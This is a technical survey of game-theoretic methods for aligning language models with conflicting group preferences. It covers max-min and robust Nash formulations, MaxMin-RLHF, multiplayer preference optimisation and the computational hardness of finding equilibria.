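Bradley–Terry votes with $\beta = 1$ change the answer. These are the win rates each policy can guarantee:

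| Policy | Votes by ranking | Bradley–Terry, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0.27 |
| Always B | 0 | 0.43 |
| Always C | 0 | 0.27 |
| Half A, half C | 0.25 | 0.38 |

B scores 0.3 below each group's favourite, so it wins $\sigma(-0.3) \approx 43\%$ of comparisons against that favourite. The mixture of A and C gives the judging group its favourite half the time, which ties, and its worst response the other half, which wins 27% of comparisons. Counting a tie as half a win, the mixture's average win rate is 38%. No other policy guarantees a higher win rate than B.

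As votes become more consistent, B's narrow losses turn into near-certain ones, and at about $\beta = 3.4$ the solution switches from B to half A and half C. Letting the adversary pick the group stops the majority from deciding alone, but it doesn't recover the strength of preference, which consistent votes don't show.

### Standards for several judges at once

The theory behind this game predates its use on language models. Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, studied comparisons along several criteria, such as the comfort and the speed of a self-driving car. The mathematics is the same if each criterion stands for a group. A comparison of two policies then produces a list of win rates, one per group, and a designer specifies a target set $S$ of acceptable lists. If a list is in $S$, any list at least as good for every group must be in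 $S$ too. The Blackwell winner is the policy that keeps the win rates as close to $S$ as possible, whatever the rival:

$$\arg\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\pi'}\;\mathrm{dist}\Big(\big(P_1(\pi \succ \pi'),\dots,P_K(\pi \succ \pi')\big),\,S\Big).$$

Suppose $S$ requires at least one half for every group, and we measure distance by the largest shortfall of any group. Then the Blackwell winner is the max-min policy, and its distance from $S$ is one half minus the value of the game.

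The name comes from David Blackwell, who in 1956 studied repeated games with several payoffs at once. In these games, a player can bring its average payoffs arbitrarily close to a convex set $S$ if, for every strategy of the opponent, it has a reply whose expected payoffs lie in $S$. The conflict over A and C meets this condition, since the player could copy the opponent's mixture and score one half with both groups. But a deployed model's policy is fixed before it faces an opponent. Bhatia and colleagues prove that the policy then cannot guarantee one half with both groups, so they minimise the shortfall.

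Their proof uses two options and two criteria in total conflict, like A and C in the running example. The only Blackwell winner is the even mixture of the two options, and they show that no reweighting of the criteria before pooling would single it out. Giving group 1 more weight produces a policy that always picks A, giving group 2 more weight produces one that always picks C, and with equal weights every policy ties. So a developer can't reproduce the adversarial judge by adjusting how much each group counts in the pooled oracle.

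For a convex target set, finding the Blackwell winner is a convex optimisation problem. With $m$ responses and $K$ groups, coming within $\varepsilon$ of the best shortfall takes on the order of $m^2K/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, up to a logarithmic factor, and for the one-half standard no method can do much better. Growing in proportion to the number of groups seems tolerable, but growing with the square of the number of responses is not if the responses are all the texts a model could write, so practical methods have to generalise from one response to another.

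Bhatia and colleagues also ran a small user study in which 50 people compared five simulated driving policies on five criteria and overall. One policy won the overall comparison. For two target sets fixed in advance, the researchers computed the Blackwell winners, both of them mixtures, and asked 41 other people to compare them with the overall winner. One mixture won 66% of these votes and the other won 29%, so the result depended heavily on the target set. The reported p-value for the successful mixture is 0.03, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests because the study tested two mixtures. The setting also favored mixtures, since the car switched between policies every 18 time steps and each rider experienced a blend, whereas someone who asks a chatbot a question gets either A or C.

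### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) is one of two methods from that year that applied the worst-case idea to language models. It replaces win rates with rewards and maximises the expected reward of the worst-off group, minus the usual KL penalty. This is the egalitarian rule from welfare economics, which is also a candidate rule for bargaining over a policy.

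The method needs a record of which annotator made each comparison, but no group labels. It starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices, refits each model on its own annotators, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It then trains the policy in rounds. In each round, it finds the group with the lowest score under the current policy and takes a reinforcement-learning step to increase that group's reward.

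In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different tastes. A single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time when the groups were equal in size, but only 42% of the time, worse than guessing, when the first group was ten times as large. On one of three datasets, the policy trained on the 10:1 data beat the original model in 56% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 45% by the second group's. With MaxMin-RLHF, the figures were 58% for the first group and 56% for the second.

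That comparison is probably too generous to MaxMin-RLHF, because its reward models seem to have come from evenly split users. Compared with ordinary RLHF on evenly split data, MaxMin-RLHF raised the second group's win rate by 3, 8 and 2 points on the three datasets. The evaluation used 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about seven points. A separate test with GPT-2 gave a clearer result, but the groups weren't really in conflict, because 80% of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, and a review can be both.

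With the true utilities of the running example, this objective selects B, which gives both groups 0.7. However, comparisons determine a group's Bradley–Terry rewards only up to a constant, so adding 1 to all of group 2's rewards fits the data equally well. Group 1 then looks worse off under every policy, and the method selects A. Someone has to choose a common zero point for the groups, and that choice can change the outcome. Win rates avoid this problem because a win rate of one half means the same thing for every group.

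Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, skip the reward model and train the policy directly on labelled comparisons. If $L_g(\pi)$ measures how badly the policy predicts group $g$'s choices, they solve

$$\min_\pi\;\max_{\alpha}\;\sum_g \alpha_g L_g(\pi),$$

where the weights $\alpha_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. This is a zero-sum game between the policy and the weights. Each step draws a comparison, raises the weight of its group by a factor that grows with the loss, rescales the weights, and updates the policy in proportion to the group's weight. The method corrects for group size, so a group doesn't lose influence by contributing fewer comparisons. For convex losses, which in practice means training only the model's last layer, the error of the average policy shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps.

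Ramesh and colleagues tested this with a 2-billion-parameter model on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each country, they treated the most popular answer to a question as better than another answer picked at random. Compared with ordinary training, the robust version lowered the loss for the worst-served country and narrowed the spread between countries, mainly by shifting weight to the two countries whose answers the model predicted worst at the start.

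This protection is weaker than it sounds because the model can see in the prompt which group is asking. In the running example, it could answer A to group 1 and C to group 2, leaving no conflict to settle. The worst-case rule only determines which group gets more training effort. It can also direct too much effort to a group whose own members disagree, because no policy can remove the high loss their disagreement causes.

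Later work includes *MPO* (2025), which describes both MaxMin-RLHF and fixed weighted sums of rewards as having notable practical limitations. It combines policies already trained for separate preferences instead of training a new one. Cai and colleagues, also writing later, class group-robust training as welfare optimisation rather than a game, and warn that the result depends strongly on the welfare function. Their classification seems fair for these methods, since the adversary doesn't represent anyone and only marks where the policy is weakest.

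### When the judge is only partly known

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, return to win rates but replace the list of groups with a continuous range of possible judges. Their aim is to guard against slim pooled majorities, which sampling noise or a change in who uses the model can reverse. They start from an estimated oracle $p^*$ and let the adversary use any oracle $p$ close to it. The ambiguity set contains every $p$ with

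$$D(p\,\|\,p^*) = \sum_{i<j}\left[p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{p^*_{ij}} + (1-p_{ij})\log\frac{1-p_{ij}}{1-p^*_{ij}}\right] \le \rho,$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that response $i$ beats response $j$. The radius $\rho$ is a single budget that the adversary can spread over all pairs or spend on one. The learner then solves

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\nu}\;\min_{p:\,D(p\|p^*)\le\rho}\;\Big[P_p(\pi \succ \nu) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big],$$

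where $\nu$ is the rival's policy.

In the running example with votes by ranking, the adversary needs a radius of 0.02 to erase A's lead over B, 0.06 to make all three pairs even, and 2.75 to turn the oracle into group 2's own judgement. Ahmed and colleagues train with radii from 0.005 to 0.4, which allow a moderate change in the mix of judges but are far too small for group 2 to become the only judge. The set also contains oracles that no mixture of the groups would produce, such as one that changes only the preference between A and B.

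#### Why the inner problem is hard

For a fixed learner policy and a fixed oracle, the rival's best reply has a closed form: it gives response $j$ with probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(j)\,e^{-b_j/\tau}$, where $b_j$ is the learner's win rate against $j$. Substituting this reply leaves the adversary to minimise

$$-\tau\log\sum_j \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(j)\,e^{-b_j(\pi,p)/\tau}$$

over the ambiguity set. Each $b_j$ is linear in $p$, so the expression is concave in $p$. A concave function is shaped like a dome. Its lowest points lie on the edge of the allowed region, and a search that walks downhill can stop at the wrong one. Minimising a concave function over a convex set is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves all such problems in polynomial time. (This is a separate obstacle from the PPAD-hardness that can arise when each group has its own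 player.)

Ahmed and colleagues state this as a remark about the general class of problems and do not prove that their own problem is NP-hard. Some closely related problems are easy. Without the rival's KL penalty, the rival can stick to a single response, and finding the worst oracle for each response is a convex problem. If the adversary may only choose among $K$ groups and their mixtures, the objective is concave in that choice, so its minimum is at a single group and can be found by checking each one. When both policies are fixed, the win rate is linear in $p$, and Ahmed and colleagues' proof treats finding the worst oracle as a convex program, although they also suggest that the shared budget could make this step hard.

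#### Four players in two teams

To get around the hard problem, Ahmed and colleagues turn the budget into a price. A new variable $\gamma$ charges the adversary for moving the oracle, and the payoff becomes

$$F(\pi,\gamma,\nu,p) = P_p(\pi\succ\nu) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \gamma\,\big(D(p\|p^*) - \rho\big).$$

The policy $\pi$ and the variable $\gamma$ are chosen to maximise $F$, while the rival $\nu$ and the oracle $p$ are chosen to minimise it. An exact reformulation would set $\gamma$ after the rival has moved. The proxy game sets it before, which can only lower the learner's value, so the proxy's value never exceeds the true one by more than a small error $\delta$. This error arises because the proxy keeps the oracle's probabilities at least $\delta$ away from 0 and 1.

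If the price never falls below some $\gamma_{\min}$ with $\tau\gamma_{\min} \ge \tfrac14$, the penalties are curved enough to make the minimising team's problem convex. The proxy is then an ordinary zero-sum game between two teams, and it understates the true value by at most $\rho\gamma_{\min}$. All four players update at once by a form of mirror descent that also extrapolates from the last change in the gradient. After $T$ rounds, with $\delta$ shrinking like $1/\sqrt{T}$, the average policy is within

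$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \rho\,\gamma_{\min}\right)$$

of the best robust policy. A further assumption about the best price removes the second term.

The guarantee looks much weaker once actual values are substituted. Since $\gamma_{\min}$ is at least $1/(4\tau)$, the second term is at least $\rho/(4\tau)$. One of the paper's experiments uses $\tau = 0.05$ and $\rho = 0.2$, which makes this lower bound 1, the entire range of a win rate. The constant in front of the first term grows at least like $\tau e^{1/\tau}$, which is about 24 million at $\tau = 0.05$. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that none of their experiments verifies the guarantees, so the case for the method depends on its empirical performance.

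#### What the tests found

The cleanest test used 60 artificial prompts with three responses each. The preferences formed a cycle with two large majorities and one slim one, which a small budget could reverse. With so few responses, the researchers could solve the inner problem exactly. At a radius of 0.2, robust training raised the worst-case value on all 60 prompts and closed 96% of the gap between the non-robust policy and the best possible one. But when the true deviation was only 0.05, the policy trained for a radius of 0.4 was too cautious and did worse than the non-robust policy on every prompt.

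The test closest to group conflict used 8,000 opening sentences from film reviews, with eight machine-written continuations of each. Three simulated groups of annotators scored them: one preferred detailed analysis, one short and direct text, and one balanced text that mentioned strengths and weaknesses. The estimated oracle was the equal mixture of the three. For each prompt, the researchers drew 600 altered oracles and counted how often the robust policy beat the non-robust one in at least half of comparisons. These are the shares at $\tau = 0.01$:

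| Training radius | Random changes, size 0.05 | Random changes, size 0.50 | Changed group mix, size 0.05 | Changed group mix, size 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98.6% | 84.4% | 97.4% | 81.8% |
| 0.10 | 97.8% | 81.4% | 96.2% | 81.1% |
| 0.15 | 93.4% | 76.6% | 91.7% | 77.5% |

The robust policy wins under most oracles, including ones far outside the set it was trained for, and a wider radius does not improve this result. But the measure counts a win by 50.1% the same as a win by 90%. It also averages over altered oracles without reporting results for each of the three groups, so a method could score well even if the same group always came last.

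Ahmed and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to summarise text and had three unrelated language models judge the summaries. The robust model won between 58% and 73% of comparisons in five of six set-ups and tied in the sixth. This supports the claim that the method works with an unfamiliar judge, but it doesn't specifically show that the method works for a divided population.

### Small groups and extreme groups

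The pure max-min game gives control to whoever is hardest to please, which is the usual objection to worst-case rules. With votes by ranking, the solution to the running example would still be half A and half C if group 2 were 1% of the population. If a third group of any size ranked first a response D that everyone else ranked last, the policy would have to answer D a third of the time. The solution also depends on how the population is divided into groups. If group 2 split into two groups that preferred different phrasings of C, versions of C would make up two thirds of the answers.

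Rules based on rewards have a different weakness, because a group can gain influence by being dissatisfied with everything. Suppose a third group values A, B and C at 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The max-min policy then changes from always choosing B to choosing C 75% of the time and B 25% of the time. Group 1's expected reward drops from 0.7 to 0.175 so that the new group's can rise from 0.1 to 0.175.

One reply is to give groups different weights. Ramesh and colleagues concede that the max-min objective may be too conservative and offer a parameter that trades the worst group's result against the average, but they leave open how to set it. The target sets of Bhatia and colleagues allow a separate standard for each group. If the standards are proportional to group size, with a win rate of 0.3 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 2, the only policy that meets both in the running example answers A 60% of the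 time and C 40%.

A minimum size is another option. A plain cut-off at 5% would give a group of 6% full protection and a group of 4% none. It works more smoothly to require that the adversary's judges make up at least, say, half of the population, whatever groups they come from. Splitting a faction into smaller groups then gains nothing. A developer can also bound the set directly, by limiting how far each group's share may move. With votes by ranking, these limits lead to the following solutions:

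| What the adversary may choose | Policy | Guaranteed win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1's share, from 50% to 70% | Always A | 0.50 |
| Group 1's share, from 45% to 75% | 83% A, 17% C | 0.46 |
| Any half of the population | 62.5% A, 37.5% C | 0.31 |
| Either group alone | 50% A, 50% C | 0.25 |

The limits turn an all-or-nothing rule into a gradual one. But group 2 gets nothing until the set is wide enough for group 1 to lose its majority, so choosing the width means deciding how much protection a minority deserves. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that experts or users choose it, or that developers derive it from sampling error. Sampling error seems the wrong basis when the groups truly disagree, because it shrinks as data accumulate, and with enough data the policy would go back to always answering A. The mathematics also can't settle whether an extreme group should count at all. Zhong and colleagues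 state that their framework takes as given who the parties are, how much weight each gets and which preferences are admissible.

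## Giving each group its own player

The adversary in the worst-case game picks a judge but has no preferences among the responses. To put the groups themselves into the game, a developer can train one policy per group and score each policy with that group's own oracle. With $K$ groups, player $g$ chooses a policy $\pi_g$ and receives

$$u_g(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{h\ne g} P_g(\pi_g \succ \pi_h) \;-\; \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_g\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

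A player does well when its own group prefers its answers to the other players'. In the general template Cai and colleagues give for such games, each player has its own set of policies and its own utility, and an equilibrium consists of one policy per player.

With two groups and no penalty, the payoffs add up to

$$P_1(\pi_1 \succ \pi_2) + P_2(\pi_2 \succ \pi_1) = 1 + \big[P_1(\pi_1 \succ \pi_2) - P_2(\pi_1 \succ \pi_2)\big].$$

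The bracket measures how much more group 1 favours $\pi_1$ over $\pi_2$ than group 2 does. If the groups agree, it is zero and the game reduces to the constant-sum game of NLHF. In the running example with votes by ranking, the total is 2 when player 1 answers A and player 2 answers C, 1 when both give the same response, and 0 when player 1 answers C and player 2 answers A. Because the total varies, the game is general-sum, and the proofs behind NLHF no longer apply.

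### What the minimax theorem no longer supplies

Roughgarden (2018), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, shows what goes wrong with a classic two-by-two game known as the Battle of the Sexes. Alice and Bob each choose a restaurant without consulting the other. Alice prefers Italian food and Bob prefers Thai, but both would rather eat together than alone. The first number in each cell is Alice's payoff and the second is Bob's:

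| | Bob: Italian | Bob: Thai |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: Italian | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Alice: Thai | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both going to the Italian restaurant is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the Thai one. In a third equilibrium, each picks their own favourite two thirds of the time. They then eat apart five times out of nine, and each gets an average payoff of 2/3, which is less than either would get by always giving in to the other.

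In a two-player constant-sum game, a given player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, called the value of the game. Here Alice gets 2, 1 or 2/3 depending on the equilibrium. If Alice and Bob were two groups, we would have to choose an equilibrium before we could say what each group would get, and the groups would disagree about which one to choose.

Equilibrium strategies are also no longer interchangeable. If Alice plays her part of the Italian equilibrium and Bob plays his part of the Thai one, both get nothing. The proof that NLHF with a KL penalty has exactly one equilibrium relied on interchangeability, so it fails here. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) studies a family of games that includes the one above. An equilibrium exists at any penalty strength, and it is unique if every player's penalty is above ½. Below that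 there can be several, and the paper gives a two-player example with three. A penalty of ½ is very strong because it limits how much training can change the odds between any two responses to a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$.

For alignment, the most important loss in moving to a general-sum game is the guarantee against any opponent. An NLHF policy wins at least half its comparisons whatever the opponent does, because an opponent can lower the policy's win rate only by raising its own. In the mixed equilibrium, Alice expects 2/3. If Bob switches to always choosing Thai, he lowers Alice's payoff to 1/3 without lowering his own. Alice could guarantee herself 2/3 by choosing Italian only a third of the time, but that isn't her equilibrium strategy. In a general-sum game, an equilibrium policy is a good reply to particular opponents and may do badly against others.

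Averaged self-play also loses its guarantee. In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players have low regret, their average strategies are close to an equilibrium. This holds because Bob's average payoff is minus Alice's, so both regret conditions constrain the same number.

With separate payoffs, players can have no regret even though their average strategies are not an equilibrium. Suppose Alice and Bob go out together every day, alternating between the Italian and Thai restaurants. Each averages 1.5, while the best fixed choice would have averaged 1, so neither has any regret. Each person's average strategy is an even split between the restaurants. But if they chose independently using those strategies, Alice would average 0.75, and she could get 1 by always choosing Italian. No-regret play still approaches a weaker solution, called a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the players'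 choices may be coordinated. A developer who stores only each player's average policy loses that coordination.

With some learning rules, even the players' average play does not settle. In fictitious play, each player plays a best response to the average of the opponent's past choices. Average play then converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but in 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a general-sum, three-by-three variation on rock-paper-scissors in which it does not converge. Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but finding one is computationally hard in general.

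### Many players, one oracle

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents the best-known attempt to train language models in games with more than two players. The method, MNPO, has two versions, and only one gives the players different preferences.

In the shared-oracle version, $n$ policies compete and the same oracle judges them all. Each round, player $i$ moves to

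$$\pi_i^{(t+1)}(y) \;\propto\; \Big(\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_j^{(t)}(y)\Big)^{\frac{1}{n-1}} \exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}P\big(y\succ\pi_j^{(t)}\big)\Big).$$

The first factor is the geometric mean of the opponents' current policies. The second raises the probability of responses that beat those opponents on average. Wu and colleagues state that the average policy over $T$ rounds comes within $O(1/\sqrt T)$ of an equilibrium.

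That is the same rate as for two players, because the update reduces to ordinary NLHF self-play if all the players start from the same policy. The formula then gives them all the same next policy, so they stay identical, and the geometric mean of identical policies is the policy itself.

Cai and Zheng (2026) point out in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* that when each player's payoff is its average win rate against the others, the NLHF policy is already a symmetric equilibrium. If everyone else plays it, no player can win more than half the time by playing something else. In the running example with votes by ranking, every player would answer A, however many players there are. Adding players gives Group 2 no more influence, because the groups were pooled before the game began.

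The shared-oracle game stays tractable with many players because each payoff is an average over two-player contests, each of which is constant-sum. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022) notes that the minimax theorem extends to such games, known as constant-sum polymatrix games. It would not be enough for tractability if the payoffs only added up to a constant across all the players. As Roughgarden points out, adding a dummy player who has one option and receives the negative of the others' total payoff turns any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game.

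In MNPO, Wu and colleagues formally define an oracle that compares one response with all the opponents' responses at once, but their update uses the average of pairwise win rates, and the convergence argument applies only to that average. Cai and Zheng report that no general result shows that no-regret self-play reaches an equilibrium in games where a player has to beat all the others' responses at once.

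In practice, the opponents in this version are earlier checkpoints of the model being trained. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, the score rose from 54.3 with two players to 57.3 with three, and a fourth player added only 0.15. Cai and Zheng accept that varied opponents help empirically but note that such opponents break the symmetry, so training no longer solves the original game. The improvement probably comes from steadier training, since the preferences are the same throughout.

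### Many players, many oracles

The heterogeneous version of MNPO gives each player its own reward model $r_i$ and an oracle $P_i$ derived from it. Player $i$ writes pairs of responses, and $P_i$ labels one the winner, $y_w$, and the other the loser, $y_l$. With squared error as the distance measure, the player then minimises the expected value of

$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi_i(y_w)}{\pi_i(y_l)} \;-\; \sum_{j\neq i}\lambda_j\log\frac{\pi_j(y_w)}{\pi_j(y_l)} \;-\; \eta\,\delta_i\Big)^2,$$

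where $\delta_i$ is a target gap set by the player's reward model and the weights $\lambda_j$ say how much each opponent counts. Player $i$ therefore learns to favour the winner more strongly than its opponents do, by a margin that depends on its own rewards.

Wu and colleagues say plainly that this game is general-sum, that the update has no formal convergence to a Nash equilibrium, and that the guarantees of the shared-oracle version do not carry over. In place of the usual measure of distance from equilibrium, they define a gap for each player:

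$$\mathrm{DualGap}_i = \max_{\pi'}\,J_i(\pi',\pi_{-i}) - J_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}).$$

Here $J_i$ is player $i$'s payoff and $\pi_{-i}$ denotes the other players' current policies. The gap is the most that player $i$ could gain by changing its policy alone. If every gap is zero, the policies form a Nash equilibrium. But a zero gap implies much less here than in NLHF. It means only that player $i$ cannot do better against the current opponents, and does not measure how well the groups fare under any one of the policies.

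The experiment trained Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, for three rounds. The heterogeneous version used three publicly available reward models, ArmoRM, Skywork-Reward-V2 and Athene, and so produced three policies. INPO is the two-player method of Zhang and colleagues. GPT-5-mini judged all the benchmarks. The first two report win rates in per cent, and the third reports a score out of ten.

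| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 50.2 | 45.0 | 6.49 |
| INPO | 56.1 | 48.0 | 6.95 |
| MNPO, shared oracle | 57.3 | 52.3 | 7.03 |
| MNPO, ArmoRM player | 57.6 | 50.9 | 7.52 |
| MNPO, Skywork player | 56.0 | 50.3 | 7.40 |
| MNPO, Athene player | 59.6 | 51.2 | 7.07 |

The heterogeneous players beat INPO on every score except one near-tie. Compared with the shared-oracle version, all three do better on MT-Bench and worse on Arena-Hard, and their AlpacaEval results are mixed. The heterogeneous version also had an advantage in this comparison, because it learned from three reward models while the shared-oracle version learned from ArmoRM alone. With only two reward models, the heterogeneous players averaged between 54.3 and 55.7 on AlpacaEval, below INPO. Training with several oracles is therefore workable despite the missing theory,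 but there is only weak evidence that it improves on a single oracle.

None of this tests a conflict between people. The three reward models are all meant to measure how good an answer is, and none of them represents a group of people. They differ roughly as competent graders do, and a response that one rates highly will usually score well with the others. A single outside judge scored every policy for general quality. An experiment on group conflict would need oracles that rank the same answers in opposite orders, and would report how each group rates each policy.

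### Why the players do not compromise

Suppose the groups do rank the responses in opposite orders, and each group's preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model with reward $r_g$. Without a KL penalty, player $g$'s dominant strategy is to always give its group's favourite response, whatever the other players do. This is because the higher a response's reward $r_g(y)$, the more likely it is to beat any opposing response $y'$. The favourite therefore wins more often than any other response against every $y'$, and so against every mixture of them.

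In the running example, player 1 always answers A and player 2 always answers C. This is the only equilibrium, and any sensible learning algorithm will find it, so there is no problem of multiple equilibria or of self-play going in circles. But the result is useless as a compromise, because neither player ever answers B, which both groups value at 0.7. Each player gives the same answer it would have given if trained alone on its own group's comparisons.

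Votes by ranking change this only slightly. A is still never worse than B for player 1, but B also wins every time against an opponent who always answers C. This creates extra equilibria in which one player gives its group's favourite and the other gives B, or mixes B with its own group's favourite. Both players always answering B is still not an equilibrium, because either could raise its win rate from one half to one by switching to its group's favourite.

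With Bradley–Terry votes at $\beta = 1$, each player also wins more of its comparisons when they answer A and C (73%) than when both answer B (50%). The payoff measures how much a group prefers its own player's model to the other player's, and that preference is strongest when the models are far apart. The payoff doesn't measure how satisfied the group is with the answers people eventually receive.

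A KL penalty reduces the split but doesn't remove it. With the same votes, $\tau = 0.1$ and a reference policy that gives each response a third of the time, player 1 answers A, B and C about 62%, 32% and 6% of the time, and player 2 does the reverse. A stronger penalty brings the two policies closer together, but only by holding both near the reference policy. Vojnović proves a general version of this. The players share a policy at equilibrium only if one distribution is the best reply for all of them at once, and when any two players' preferences differ, that condition has more equations than unknowns. It can hold by coincidence, but players with different preferences typically end up with different policies.

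The dominance argument holds only if each group's preferences come from a single reward. If a group's preferences form a cycle, no response is best against every opponent, and the players' choices depend on each other again. But when two blocs have clear and opposed favourites, giving each its own player only reproduces their conflict.

### Which policy to deploy

The heterogeneous version of MNPO returns a list of policies, one per player, but most developers want to release one model. In the Gemma experiment, developers could pick the player with the best benchmark scores. When the players represent opposed groups, picking one player's policy favors that group over the others.

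A developer could instead draw a player at random for each prompt, in proportion to group size. The model then answers A 60% of the time and C 40%, which gives group 1 an expected utility of 0.6 and group 2 an expected utility of 0.4. Both would get 0.7 from B. Rewarding the players for these expected utilities instead of win rates would not help, because player 1 can change only its own answer, and group 1 gets the most from A. If both players answered B and player 1 switched to A, group 1's expected utility would rise from 0.7 to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88, and group 2's would fall to 0.28. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each player gains by abandoning B, but both groups lose when both players do so.

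Vojnović offers a guarantee for such mixtures that sounds reassuring. At any equilibrium, a weighted average of the players' policies is an approximate maximal lottery for the oracle that pools the groups with the same weights. But this holds for every choice of weights, so it gives no reason to prefer one. The bound on the error also grows with the distance between the players' policies. For the 60–40 mixture of A and C, it allows the win rate to fall 1.8 below one half, which is no restriction at all. (With votes by ranking, the mixture's worst result is actually 46%, against a policy that always answers A.)

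Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities gives a different answer from averaging the probabilities themselves. The plain average of the two penalised policies above, with 62%, 32% and 6% in opposite orders, gives A and C 34% each and B 32%. Their geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1, gives B 45% and the other two 27% each, because a response's geometric mean is low if either player gives it a very low probability. At $\tau = 0.01$, the geometric mean gives B about 99%. The compromise can therefore be recovered from the two policies, but this depends on the developer's choice of averaging rule, which the game does not determine. Serving each group its own policy avoids that choice, but requires knowing which group each user belongs to. Brodkey and colleagues assume that group membership is available during both training and deployment.

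Another possibility is to change what the players stay close to. In the game as defined, every player pays for leaving a fixed reference policy. In the loss that Wu and colleagues use for heterogeneous oracles, the other players' policies take the place of the reference. Suppose two players each use the other's latest policy as their reference, with weight 1, and the target gap is the difference in their own group's rewards. Exact training would then give

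$$\pi_1^{(t+1)} \propto \pi_2^{(t)}\,e^{\eta r_1}, \qquad \pi_2^{(t+1)} \propto \pi_1^{(t)}\,e^{\eta r_2}.$$

Over two rounds, each policy is multiplied by $e^{\eta(r_1+r_2)}$ and rescaled. In the running example, the sums $r_1+r_2$ are 1 for A, 1.4 for B and 1 for C, so both players move towards B, even though B is neither group's favourite. If each player gives the other's policy a weight $\theta$ below 1, player 1 ends up ranking responses by $r_1 + \theta r_2$, and B becomes its most likely answer once $\theta$ exceeds about 0.43. Wu and colleagues do not analyse this effect, and three rounds of training may be too few to show it.

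Vojnović proves the general result for networks in which each player's reference is an average of the others' current policies and rewards stay fixed. If every player can influence every other, directly or indirectly, all converge on the response with the highest weighted sum of rewards. A player's weight is its long-run share of influence divided by the strength of its own penalty. In a test, three copies of a small language model each learned to favour a different human-rated attribute of responses. After 25 rounds, their combined policy favoured the predicted response on 94% of prompts in one configuration and 93% in another, counting only prompts where the weighting changed the prediction. The models chose between two given responses, and the attributes were again aspects of quality.

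This procedure produces one policy, but the compromise comes from adding rewards. A developer who can see all the rewards could add them directly and run ordinary RLHF, so separate players are useful mainly when institutions cannot share their data. Adding rewards also requires a common scale. In the running example with equal weights, tripling all of group 2's rewards moves both players from B to C.

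Replacing the fixed rewards with win rates against the other players' current policies limits this effect, because no preference can count for more than a guaranteed win. It can also reverse the decision. In one of Vojnović's examples, a player with a quarter of the influence strongly prefers one response, and two other players mildly prefer a different one. The strong preference prevails when the players use fixed rewards, and the majority's mild preference prevails when they use win rates. The outcome therefore depends on a training choice that developers might easily mistake for a technical detail.

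## How hard the equilibria are to compute

The pooled preference game and the game in which an adversary picks the judging group both reduce to linear programs. When each group has its own player, no such reduction is available. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, but no known algorithm finds one in polynomial time for every game, and most researchers doubt that such an algorithm exists. This difficulty arises even with two groups if their preferences are too complicated for a Bradley–Terry model.

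### PPAD and the end of the line

Computer scientists usually show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-complete. An efficient algorithm for one NP-complete problem would solve thousands of others, such as deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. This method doesn't suit equilibria because, as Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) explain in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, NP-complete problems seem to get much of their difficulty from the possibility that no solution exists, and an equilibrium always exists.

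In 1991 Papadimitriou introduced the class PPAD for problems of this kind. Its standard problem, End of the Line, uses a directed graph whose nodes are all the strings of $n$ bits, far too many to list. Two small circuits describe the graph. For each node, $S$ computes a candidate successor and $P$ computes a candidate predecessor. An arrow runs from $x$ to $y$ when $S(x)=y$ and $P(y)=x$. Each node therefore has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the graph consists of separate lines, loops and isolated nodes. The all-zeros string has an arrow out and none in, so it starts a line, and that line must end. The task is to find its end, or either end of any other line.

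Walking along the line works, but it can take about $2^n$ steps, which for $n = 300$ is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A faster method would have to exploit the inner workings of the two circuits, and nobody has found a general way to do so. A problem is in PPAD if it can be efficiently translated into End of the Line. It is PPAD-hard if End of the Line can be efficiently translated into it, and PPAD-complete if both hold.

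Finding an equilibrium belongs to PPAD because of the way Nash proved that equilibria exist. For a player with policy $\pi$, let $g(y)$ be the amount by which response $y$ would do better than $\pi$ against the other players, or zero if it would do no better. Nash's function moves probability towards the better responses:

$$f(\pi)(y) = \frac{\pi(y)+g(y)}{1+\sum_z g(z)}.$$

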